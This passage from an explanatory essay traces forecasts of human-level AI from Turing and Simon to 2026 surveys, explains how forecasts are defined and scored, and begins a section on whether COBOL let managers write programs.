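# Forecasts of human-level AI: why the dates have so often been too early

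## What is being forecast, and when is a forecast too early?

Human-level AI is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. Many researchers and companies call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. People have long tried to predict when it will arrive. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) starts with the mathematician Alan Turing, who estimated in 1950 that computers would pass for human in 30% of test conversations by 2000. Computer scientists, company heads and journalists have since offered many more dates, some for human-level AI and some for narrower goals, such as driverless cars or software that would let a business do without programmers. Many of those dates have passed without the predicted event.

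The technology behind the forecasts has changed considerably over that time. From the 1950s to the 1980s, most researchers worked on symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. A simple example is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used fixed patterns to turn a user's own words back into questions. A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. A training procedure adjusts those numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples, so programmers don't write the rules themselves. Large language models, the basis of the leading AI systems of the 2020s, are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text.

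### Capability, deployment and economic effect

Suppose someone predicted in 2022 that "machines will do accountants' work by 2030." In 2030, a laboratory gives its newest system the books of two hundred companies, and in a blind comparison senior accountants rate its accounts and tax returns as highly as those of qualified staff. But only one accountancy firm in fifteen uses the system for anything beyond data entry, because the law still requires a human signature on an audit and most clients keep their records in old software. The country also employs slightly more accountants than it did in 2022.

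The sentence was true as a forecast of capability (what a system can do when tested), but false as a forecast of either deployment (the use of a system in real work) or economic effect (jobs lost or output gained). The forecaster and the critics could therefore agree on all the facts and still argue about whether the forecast was right.

Wide deployment would not settle the economic question either. If every firm adopted the system and the price of a set of accounts halved, businesses might order so many more sets that the number of accountants rose.

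Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, draw much the same distinction for AI as a whole. They point out that computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will first appear, while economists usually forecast when the economy will be transformed, so one person's "AGI by 2030" and another's "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be correct. They also caution that the long delays of earlier technologies may not carry over to software that companies can distribute over the internet almost at once, and that a capable enough system might help deploy itself.

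Some forecasters distinguish between when AI will be able to do jobs and when it will actually do them. The blog essay *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. It separately estimates the "diffusion gap", the time from that point until AI actually does half of those jobs, and gives a 50% chance that the gap is under ten years. Together, the two estimates imply a date in the mid-2040s or later for that level of use, though a reader who remembers only "AGI by 2034" might expect AI to be doing most office work in 2035.

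In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and staff at Anthropic, the AI company that published the study. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI would be capable of four-fifths or more of the work they do now, but only 5% of US workers thought so about their own jobs. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was very similar. This suggests that the two groups disagree mainly about AI's capability, and less about its consequences. But they also do different work, and a programmer and a nurse could give opposite answers about their own jobs without disagreeing about AI.

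Forecasters also disagree about the economic effects of AGI, even when they assume it has arrived. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has a question on the share of the US population that will be employed five years after AGI arrives. In late October 2026 the central forecast was 39.7%, with a range from 17.7% to 55.6%. Only 28 people had answered, so the central figure deserves little weight. The wide range is more interesting, because everyone who answered had to assume that AGI already existed.

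### What counts as human-level AI

Turing's conversation test is the oldest definition still in use. In its usual form, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and decides which is the person. For decades people considered this nearly impossible for a machine, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*. Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the test with five-minute conversations in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Their judges picked GPT-4.5, a large language model instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, over the real person 73% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

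When Temtsin (2025) removed the time limit in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, only one participant mistook the language model for a person. Participants needed more than five minutes to decide, and Temtsin suggests that short limits may explain the positive results in other studies. The choice of model and prompt may also explain some of the difference. Turing's forecast was about 25 years too early if judged by the five-minute test. Machines had still not passed Temtsin's version in 2025, so by that test the error was still growing.

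A program can of course pass for a person in a chat without being able to do a person's job, and most later definitions ask for more. Metaculus has two questions of different difficulty. An early version of the easier one, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, set four tests for a single system:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win a silver prize in the Loebner competition;
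- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that take common sense to interpret;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admission exam, working from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The question's author thought a typical college-educated person could do all of this easily. Even criteria this concrete can become hard to apply over time. The Loebner competition closed in 2020 without ever awarding its grand prize, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), so whoever settles the question must now imagine what its judges would have decided.

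The conversation test in the harder question lasts two hours, is adversarial, and allows images and audio as well as text, according to the criteria copied in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. In late October 2026, the central forecast on Metaculus was September 2027 for the easier question and November 2030 for the harder one. These dates were about three years apart, although they came from the same website on the same day. About 1,800 people had forecast on one question and 1,900 on the other.

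The definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is far stricter. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert on the institute's panel, answering in April and May 2026, expected this in 2050, provided that it happens before 2100. The definition can't explain all of the twenty-year gap between that date and Metaculus's 2030, since different people answered. Still, Sarma and colleagues give a reason to expect an earlier date from a forecasting platform: it needs criteria that someone can check, which make the target narrower and so easier to meet.

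The definitions do not form a single scale from easy to hard. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), writing for Google DeepMind, consider a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on "a wide range" of non-physical tasks. This definition requires more skill than the Forecasting Research Institute's but less breadth. They find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030.

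A definition of human-level AI can also include cost. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, uses the term "high-level machine intelligence" for AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that could do every task but cost ten times a worker's wage would not meet this definition. Forecasts also vary with the wording of the question. In the group's December 2024 survey, reported in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the 50% date was 2042 for machines that do every task and 2098 for the automation of every occupation, although the two descriptions sound similar.

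With a loose enough definition, the date of AGI can be in the past. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of the 103 researchers polled by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 said AGI already exists. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. The sample is small and is weak evidence about researchers in general, but for the respondents who said AGI already exists, any forecast of AGI in 2030 is too late.

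### How to score a forecast

The simplest case is a forecast of a single date. It is too early if the date falls before the event and too late if the date falls after it, and the error is the number of years between the two. The error is easier to judge relative to the lead time, which is the number of years from when the forecast is made to the forecast date. An error of ten years is modest for a forecast made 50 years ahead, as Turing's was, but very large for one made two years ahead.

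Most forecasts have to be converted to a single year before they can be checked. Armstrong and Sotala did this for 95 dated predictions. If a forecaster gave a range, Armstrong took the midpoint, rounded down, so "between 2030 and 2045" became 2037. If the forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the middle estimate. A median forecast is either the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, or the middle answer of a group.

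The procedure does not give a single date for some phrases. If someone wrote in 1970 that human-level AI would come "within thirty years", the date is 2000 if the phrase marks an end point and 1985, the midpoint, if it marks a range. Armstrong had to decide such cases from context. He and Sotala thought that Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a computer passing the Turing test by 2029 needed no translation. That now looks optimistic, because two experiments on the test, published in the same year, reached opposite results.

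Reducing everything to one year also discards what the forecaster thought about the other years. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, around their median of 2050. If they are well calibrated, events they describe this way should fall before the range a quarter of the time and after it another quarter. These dates also carry a condition. The panel's median chance that AGI arrives before 2100 was 80%, so the chance of having it by 2050 is nearer 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the true even-odds date lies some way beyond 2050. (This is rough, since it multiplies medians from separate questions.)

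The Brier score, (p − o)², is a common way to score a forecast that gives the probability of an event by a date. Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened by the date and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 90% to human-level AI by 2020 scores 0.81, and someone who gave 10% scores 0.01. Someone who gave 50% scores 0.25, and would have scored the same if human-level AI had arrived in 2019.

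One miss is only weak evidence against a forecast of "50% by 2020", because the forecaster thought a miss as likely as a hit. A perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect half of all such dates to pass without the event.

Suppose the same forecaster gives 50% dates for ten unrelated inventions, and seven of them fail to appear on time. That is weak evidence of bias, because seven or more misses would occur about 17% of the time even if every forecast was sound. All ten would fail only 1 time in 1,024 if the forecasts were sound, so if that happened, we could reasonably conclude that this person's dates run early.

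The calculation depends on the ten events being unrelated. If a hundred researchers said in 2000 that human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2020, their hundred misses provide little more evidence than one, because they all concern the same event over the same twenty years. Repeated forecasts of one event can still add evidence if each covers a new period. Someone who gives 50% by 1980, then in 1980 gives 50% by 2000, then in 2000 gives 50% by 2020, has missed three times. If the stated odds were right, the chance of that was one in eight, which is suggestive but far from proof. The record is also incomplete, because until human-level AI exists, only forecasts that were too early can be shown wrong. Statisticians call this censoring.

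### Forecasting from past cases

Forecasters can also use past misses to make new forecasts. Suppose a hospital is installing a new records system. The project manager adds up the remaining steps and estimates that it will be ready in ten months. A colleague instead looks up the last twenty such projects at similar hospitals and finds that fifteen ran more than half a year over. Those twenty projects are the reference class, the set of past cases chosen for comparison. The base rate is how often, or how late, something happened in that class, here 15 in 20. Taking the outside view means forecasting from the class instead of from the details of the case at hand.

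The colleague's advice works only if the class is well chosen, and there is no settled choice for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala describe the outside view as gathering examples and claiming that they all follow the same underlying trend, and they illustrate it with Kurzweil. He noticed that transistor counts, disk sizes and network capacity had all grown exponentially, placed AI in the same category, and concluded that it would advance along a similar curve. A sceptic could just as well place AI among technologies whose promoters kept announcing them too soon, and would get a much later date by the same method.

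## What did AI researchers predict from 1950 to 1990, and what happened?

Turing's forecast was narrower than most retellings of it. Turing (1950) expected that in about fifty years programmers could make a computer with about a billion binary digits of storage play his conversation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. A machine that fools three interrogators in ten meets that standard. GPT-4.5 did far better in Jones and Bergen's experiment, and according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, language models also passed as human in fifteen-minute conversations. A weaker program may have fooled 30% of judges before 2025, so the five-minute forecast was at most 25 years too early.

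Turing was right that computers would have the storage. A billion binary digits is about 125 megabytes, and ordinary desktop computers had more than that by 2000. But nobody knew how to write the program. Llama 3.1, another of the models that Jones and Bergen tested, has 405 billion adjustable numbers, so even at one binary digit each it needs 400 times the storage Turing allowed. (Someone may yet write a much smaller program that passes.)

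Turing also predicted in the same paragraph that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted." This forecast is about how people use words, and it's hard to say whether or when it came true. He called these forecasts conjectures, and thought conjectures were harmless as long as nobody confused them with proved facts.

The 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College made a much shorter-term prediction. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon suggested that ten people working for two months in 1956 could make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) calls the proposal wildly inaccurate, but argues that it would have looked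 like the most reliable estimate available at the time. McCarthy said in 2006 that the workshop fell short of his expectations because AI "is harder than we thought."

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon brought the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in elementary logic, to the Dartmouth workshop. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024) reports that it was the only working system presented there. Someone who counts the program as a significant advance could judge the proposal partly right.

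### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

On 14 November 1957, Simon spoke at the banquet of an operations research conference in Pittsburgh. Simon and Newell (1958) published the talk as their joint work in *Heuristic Problem Solving*. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that guides a search, so a program doesn't have to try every possibility. Simon argued that computers could now use heuristics on problems for which no one had an exact method.

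Simon had some evidence. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) recounts that the Logic Theorist soon proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes long extracts from the talk, which mention several other programs, including one that designed small electric motors for a manufacturer and one that played "a pretty fair game of checkers." Simon warned his audience that there were still very few successful examples, then made four predictions for the ten years to 1967.

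The first was that a computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition." When Simon said this, no program could play a complete game. Alex Bernstein of IBM wrote the first program that could in 1958, according to *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011). A year after Simon's deadline, the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet in 1978. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world's leading player, Garry Kasparov, over six games in 1997, about forty years after Simon predicted it would happen within ten.

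Even 1997 is a little early as the date the prediction came true. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a post from that year, counted the match as arguably fulfilling the prediction but noted that it was not for the official title. Crocker (1997) argued in *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* that IBM had tuned the machine specifically to beat Kasparov, and that it would probably have failed in the qualifying rounds. Later programs were clearly better than human players, so these objections move the date by a few years at most.

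Simon's second prediction was that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem." The best early candidate for such a theorem is the solution to the Robbins problem. In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins wrote down three short equations and asked whether every structure that satisfies them is a Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Steve Winker later proved by hand that the answer is yes for any such structure that also meets one extra condition. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved that the condition follows from Robbins's equations, so the answer is yes for all of them.

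Newspapers at the time considered McCune's result important, but Dean and Naibo put it well below the famous open problems. They describe his program as a refined brute-force search, working on a kind of statement that a search can settle by finding a single derivation. As of 2024, they knew of no high-profile open question whose solution could reasonably be credited to a computer. Simon's date was therefore 29 years too early on a lenient reading of "important" and at least 57 years too early on a strict one.

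The third prediction, that a computer would write music critics accept as "possessing considerable aesthetic value," has no clear outcome because Simon didn't specify which critics had to agree, or how many. ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, was already composing in the style of the Renaissance composer Palestrina, and Simon had heard from "a competent judge" that the result was aesthetically interesting. One favorable reviewer could have been enough in 1958, but no computer music would satisfy a critic who thinks that music needs a human composer.

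The fourth prediction, as given in Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs. This had plainly not happened by 1967. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies was sympathetic to the idea and owned a computer, but its staff were still not running simulations of thinking in 1969. In 1965–66 the computer ran for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them spent on debugging and maintenance. Even in Simon's own department, most of the younger psychologists he tried to recruit kept to their old methods.

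Psychologists accepted the computer as a model of the mind after personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s. Gigerenzer and Goldstein think this happened only once researchers used computers every day. The prediction was therefore at least ten years too early, and only partly right even then, since a psychologist can think of the mind as a kind of computer without writing theories as programs.

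The mathematician Richard Bellman criticised the predictions in a March 1958 letter to the journal, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019). He objected particularly to Simon's claim that there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create," which he considered irresponsible without a careful account of what the words meant. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Letter to the Editor*, summed up his view of their predictions as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist." They replied that by "think," "learn" and "create" they meant exactly what people mean when they use those words to describe human behaviour.

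Simon never gave up the predictions. In 1998 a philosopher emailed him to ask for the source of the one about chess. In their exchange, Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. He had said that each would come true "within ten years", and none clearly did in that time. Calling them successful is defensible if the point was to name things that computers would eventually do.

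### Dates for a machine that matches people

Simon also told the Pittsburgh audience that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future," but he didn't give a year. Other forecasters did. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original texts for the funder Open Philanthropy, found a series by the British mathematician I. J. Good.

In 1959 Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain," if it came within a century at all, would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2," which meant it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he put the date at 1978 and the cost at roughly $500 million, within a factor of ten. By then he meant a machine with the abilities of a "baby Newton and better," which people could educate and then ask to design its own successor. In 1965 he said only that an "ultraintelligent machine,"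 one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity, would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century. In 1970 he estimated 1994, plus or minus ten years.

In the eight years from 1962 to 1970, Good moved his predicted date sixteen years later. He was right to move it later, and he stated his uncertainty, which few others did. Still, his widest range ended in 2004, and no machine had met his definition by October 2026.

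In 1960, Simon wrote his most famous sentence, that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do." The passage around it discusses comparative advantage, the economic principle that each worker or machine should do the work at which it has the greatest relative advantage. Simon expected people to keep many jobs, including work with earth-moving equipment, face-to-face services, and some kinds of problem solving. People usually quote the sentence without this context, as a prediction that machines would make human workers unnecessary by 1980.

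Muehlhauser goes a bit too far when he concludes from this that Simon may not have meant human-level AI at all. People can keep a comparative advantage even when machines are better at everything. Suppose a firm has one worker and one machine, and the machine is better than the worker at both paperwork and gardening. It can do the work of fifty clerks or of two gardeners. For each gardener's work the machine does, the firm gives up twenty-five clerks' worth of paperwork, so the worker should do the gardening. Simon's context therefore softens his forecast about employment but not his forecast about capability. As a forecast of what machines would be able to do in 1980, the sentence was false.

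In 1961, Minsky, then 33, said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime." He died in 2016 without seeing it, though the word "may" makes the statement nearly impossible to refute. He was firmer in 1967, when he wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved" and few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. By the end of that period, a computer had beaten Kasparov at chess, but computers still could not hold a conversation.

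McCarthy supposedly expected even faster progress. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. This is a colleague's account from 25 years later, so it is weaker evidence than a statement McCarthy published himself.

### The disputed quotation in *Life*

The most startling forecast of the period, attributed to Minsky, is probably not genuine. In a November 1970 *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a mobile robot at Stanford, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "three to eight years." The machine would reportedly be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and would reach genius level a few months later.

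Muehlhauser collected the evidence against the quotation. Minsky denied it as soon as he saw it in print, and two histories of AI record that he wrote a rebuttal. Minsky later told an interviewer that Darrach had made it up. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot Shakey and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said the team never demonstrated it to him because they were changing computer systems throughout his visit. Yet Darrach described watching Shakey hurry from office to office. He also suggested that such a robot could roam the moon for months, although Shakey could barely get down a straight corridor. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald."

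Minsky may still have said something of the kind. He had an obvious reason to deny it after the date had passed, although he first denied it years earlier. Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the rebuttal. Minsky also recalled that at the time he shared McCarthy's view that AI might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing this before 1981. It is sensible to leave the quotation out of Minsky's record and judge him on what he published in 1967. Armstrong and colleagues, however, cite Darrach's article in their introduction as the example of someone claiming that AI was "just around the corner."

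### The cautious forecasters

Shannon, a founder of the field who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, sounded much more cautious than Simon and Minsky by the early 1960s. He said in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which a group of components performs a function together and no single part has an easily described job. That is a fair description of a neural network, but he expected little that was spectacular from simulated networks of nerve cells "within the next decade or two," and he was right. In 1963 he thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future," if they ever came.

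Shannon also gave a reason to doubt cautious forecasts. He wrote that people tend to extend the past in a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially, and that predictions are therefore more often too conservative than too bold.

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, expected a long partnership in which people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work. In 1960 he cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not be able to do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though Licklider added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500." His description of the partnership fit how people used computers over the following decades far better than anything in Simon's talk did.

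Some outsiders were skeptical too. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky bet that an IBM 704, a computer from the 1950s, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person if someone programmed it properly. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no expert on computers, answered, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus soon published a longer critique. Muehlhauser also points out that most early AI publications gave no dates, so optimists may be overrepresented because they wrote their expectations down.

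In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project," with the Einsteins first, and that it would take "five to 500 years." The date implied by such a range can depend heavily on how it is calculated. The ordinary midpoint, which Armstrong used for other forecasts, gives 2229. But McCarthy was evidently thinking in multiples, and the midpoint on that scale is the square root of 5 × 500, or 50 years, which gives 2027.

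### How the first optimism ended

Machine translation failed first. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported to the US National Academy of Sciences that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect." The US government then cancelled its funding for translation projects. Shannon had written three years earlier that really good translation would require a computer to have at least a primitive notion of meaning.

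The mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field in 1973, and the British government used his report as the basis for ending its support for AI research at all but two universities. Among other things, he warned about the combinatorial explosion. If a chess player has about 30 legal moves in each position, a program that looks ten moves ahead faces 30¹⁰ sequences, or nearly 600 trillion. A method that works on a small problem can therefore be useless on a slightly larger one.

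Dean and Naibo describe how the computer scientist Michael Rabin soon put a similar worry in mathematical form. He considered statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication. A program can in principle decide whether any such statement is true. But Rabin and Michael Fischer proved that for some constant c, every such program needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps for at least one statement of length n, once n is large enough. If c were 1, the bound would be about 4 billion steps at length five and 18 billion billion at length six. The result concerns the worst cases, so a program may still solve particular problems that people care about, as McCune's program did. But it rules out the hope that a general theorem prover would simply scale up.

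Lighthill still has defenders. *A Popperian Falsification of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) treats even Deep Blue's victory as ordinary data processing, in which programmers wrote human knowledge of chess into the machine. The argument fits Deep Blue fairly well but fits the neural networks of the 2020s badly, because their programmers don't write the rules.

Historians disagree about how sudden the decline was. Some date the first "AI winter," a period of low funding and low expectations, to about 1973, when the US defence research agency DARPA also cut its spending on AI. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, calls 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes." But the sources Muehlhauser read agree that by the early to mid-1970s most AI researchers had begun to see how hard human-level AI would be and had become wary of predicting when it would arrive.

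### The boom of the 1980s

When money returned, it went mainly to expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from specialists in a narrow field. A rule might read, "if the order includes a disk drive but no cable for it, add the cable." The first commercial success was R1, which helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure orders for new computers and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use by 1988 and another 500 in development. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

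Governments were more ambitious. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. American companies formed a research consortium in response, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report.

Muehlhauser found little sign that the AI boom of the 1980s brought a second wave of predictions of human-level AI. *Fortune* magazine opened a 1982 article by asking whether researchers were on the threshold of "genuine intelligence," but most of the article was about how hard it was to build even simple programs. Two years later the same writer reported that Minsky and another senior researcher, Roger Schank, thought the new systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques on cheaper computers. At a panel in 1984, near the height of the boom, AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" to warn colleagues against promising too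 much.

Muehlhauser also noted that a large collection of forecasts contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. This evidence is weaker, since he believes the collection is probably biased towards forecasts that were easy to find. A plan to build "intelligent computers" in ten years also sounds more ambitious than a program for configuring orders. On balance, his reading is still persuasive because it rests on what researchers were telling reporters and each other at the time. The disappointment at the end of the 1980s is good evidence that people overestimated the market for expert systems, but much weaker evidence about forecasts of human-level AI.

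Those three predictions, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz, were instead based on extrapolating the growth of computing power to the point where it would match an estimate of the brain's. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need to perform ten trillion operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030.

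The method is easy to write down. If computers now perform C operations a second for a given price, the brain's equivalent is B, and speed at that price doubles every D years, the wait is

D × log₂(B / C) years.

Moravec's two dates, 20 years apart, imply that D is about a year and a half. The personal computer costs 10,000 times less than the supercomputer, a difference of about 13 doublings. If he underestimated the brain's computing power by a factor of 100, the date would be only about ten years later, so a forecaster can be badly wrong about the brain and still get a usable date for the hardware.

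However, the formula leaves out the program. Supercomputers reached Moravec's speed by 2010, but human-level AI did not arrive. Shannon had made this objection in 1963, when he wrote that even with as many circuit elements as the brain has nerve cells, we would not "know how to connect them up."

### The predictions and their outcomes

For predictions of a machine that matches or surpasses people, the table's errors of "at least" a given number of years are counted up to October 2026.

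| Forecaster and year | Prediction | Date named (lead time) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | A machine fools 30% of interrogators in five minutes | About 2000 (50 years) | Met by 2025; up to 25 years too early |
| Dartmouth proposers, 1955 | Significant advance on language, concepts or self-improvement | Summer 1956 (1 year) | Below McCarthy's expectations; too vague for an exact score |
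| Simon and Newell, 1957 | World chess champion | 1967 (10 years) | 1997; 30 years too early |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Important new theorem | 1967 (10 years) | 1996 at the earliest; 29 to at least 57 years too early |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Music that critics value | 1967 (10 years) | No agreed test |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Most psychological theories take the form of programs | 1967 (10 years) | Partly true from the late 1970s; at least 10 years too early |
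| Simon, 1960 | Machines capable of any work a man can do | 1980 (20 years) | At least 46 years too early |
| Minsky, 1961 | Machines "may" surpass people | "Our lifetime" | Unmet at his death in 2016; wording too loose to refute |
| Good, 1962 | A machine at the level of Newton or better | 1978 (16 years) | At least 48 years too early |
| Minsky, 1967 | AI "substantially solved" | About 1992–1997 (25–30 years) | Unmet by 1997 |
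| Good, 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 1994 ± 10 (24 years) | At least 32 years too early; at least 22 from the end of his range |
| McCarthy, 1977 | Human-level AI | 1982–2477 (5–500 years) | Still open |
| Moravec, 1988 | A supercomputer with the power of a human brain | Before 2010 (about 22 years) | Speed reached by 2010, without human-level AI |

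## Did COBOL let managers write their own programs?

COBOL is a programming language for business whose instructions look like English sentences. A committee of US computer makers and government agencies designed it in 1959, two years after Simon made his predictions. Its designers claimed that managers would be able to read programs and that novices would be able to write them. The committee's stated aims did not include having managers write their own programs, although some people who sold or described English-like languages came close to claiming that managers would. Later accounts often merge these claims and present COBOL as an attempt to let business people do without programmers.

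### What the designers promised

In the early 1950s most programmers wrote machine code, the numerical instructions that one model of computer carries out. Grace Hopper, a mathematician who led a programming group at the maker of the UNIVAC computer, wanted computers to do more of this work. Her group wrote some of the first compilers, which are programs that translate a more convenient notation into machine code.

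In *Keynote Address*, Hopper (1978) recalled that few of the people she worked with in business data processing were comfortable with symbols. Her group therefore went through more than 500 of their programs and found that about 30 verbs covered what the programs did. In December 1953 she proposed writing business programs in English statements. Her employer released the resulting language as FLOW-MATIC in 1957.

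Hopper said that her group's early tools were for "plain, ordinary people, who had problems they wanted to solve," including business people. This is fairly close to the third claim, but she said it 25 years later, and not all business people are managers. Her talk mentions managers mostly as the people who controlled her budget. In 1955 her group offered to run a short English program for them, then swapped the English words for French and German ones to show how easy the change was. The managers thought it was obvious that an American computer couldn't understand French or German, and the group spent four months assuring them that it would only ever use English.

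Her employer, Remington Rand, expected more of its customers. *Hopper Invents the Computer Language COBOL* (Mannikko, 2021) reports that the company argued the average business person would rather enter MULTIPLY A BY B than a × b. This implies that business people would enter code themselves, but preferring one notation is little evidence that they could write a whole payroll program.

COBOL began as a response to a different problem, which was that a program for one make of computer would not run on another. According to a 1959 survey, programming cost an average of $800,000 per installation, and translating the programs for new hardware cost an average of $600,000. The US Defense Department, which had 225 computers and 175 more on order, invited users and manufacturers to the Pentagon in May 1959 to consider "a common business language for automatic digital computers," as the invitation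 is quoted in *A Superb Manager Indeed*, a participant's memoir. The 41 people who came agreed that more people should be able to program. Most also wanted the language to use as much English as possible and to be easy to use, even if that made it less powerful.

The Defense Department published the committee's specification in April 1960 as *Cobol, report to Conference on Data Systems Languages*. Its stated objectives were to make programs portable and easy to write, to make moving to new machines cheap, and to suit inexperienced programmers.

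Jean Sammet, who led much of the design work, later wrote the standard history of the language. In a passage reproduced in XPUB's *Materials*, she says the committee intended and expected that COBOL "could be used by novice programmers and read by the management." She also admits that the committee gave little thought to making COBOL easy to learn and never set criteria or tests for readability. Sammet was describing her own project, but she reports in *Brief Summary of the Early History of COBOL* (1985) that most of the key participants read her history in draft and generally did not object.

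The trade press of the time was often careful too. HOPL's *COBOL*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of programming languages, reproduces several articles from it. In 1959 Charles Katz of General Electric described a growing number of "nonprogrammer" users, experts in their own fields who wanted results quickly. But he called it absurd to think that common languages would solve all computing problems, and said the time when people could just state a problem and let the computer choose a method had "not yet come." In its 1961 announcement of COBOL for the 1401 computer, IBM promised savings in programming time and addressed programmers throughout.

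Some people did promise more than this, though. In the early 1960s the British programmer Alex d'Agapeyeff complained of "widespread claims that 'anyone can now write programs'," which he called highly misleading. In the same article, extracted in HOPL's *FLOW-MATIC*, he added that the existing languages were rather difficult to learn. He doesn't name who made the claims, but since he was complaining about them at the time, later writers can't have invented them.

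Later writers did claim that COBOL's designers meant it for people with little programming skill. O'Reilly's *On COBOL* describes a language "that required minimal programming skills," then concedes that the inventors didn't put it that way. *Claim Definition* (2026), an online fact-check, rates it almost certain that COBOL was meant to let "businesspeople express what they wanted." One of its main pieces of evidence is Sammet's sentence, but that sentence describes novice programmers writing COBOL and management only reading it.

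### How English-like programs work

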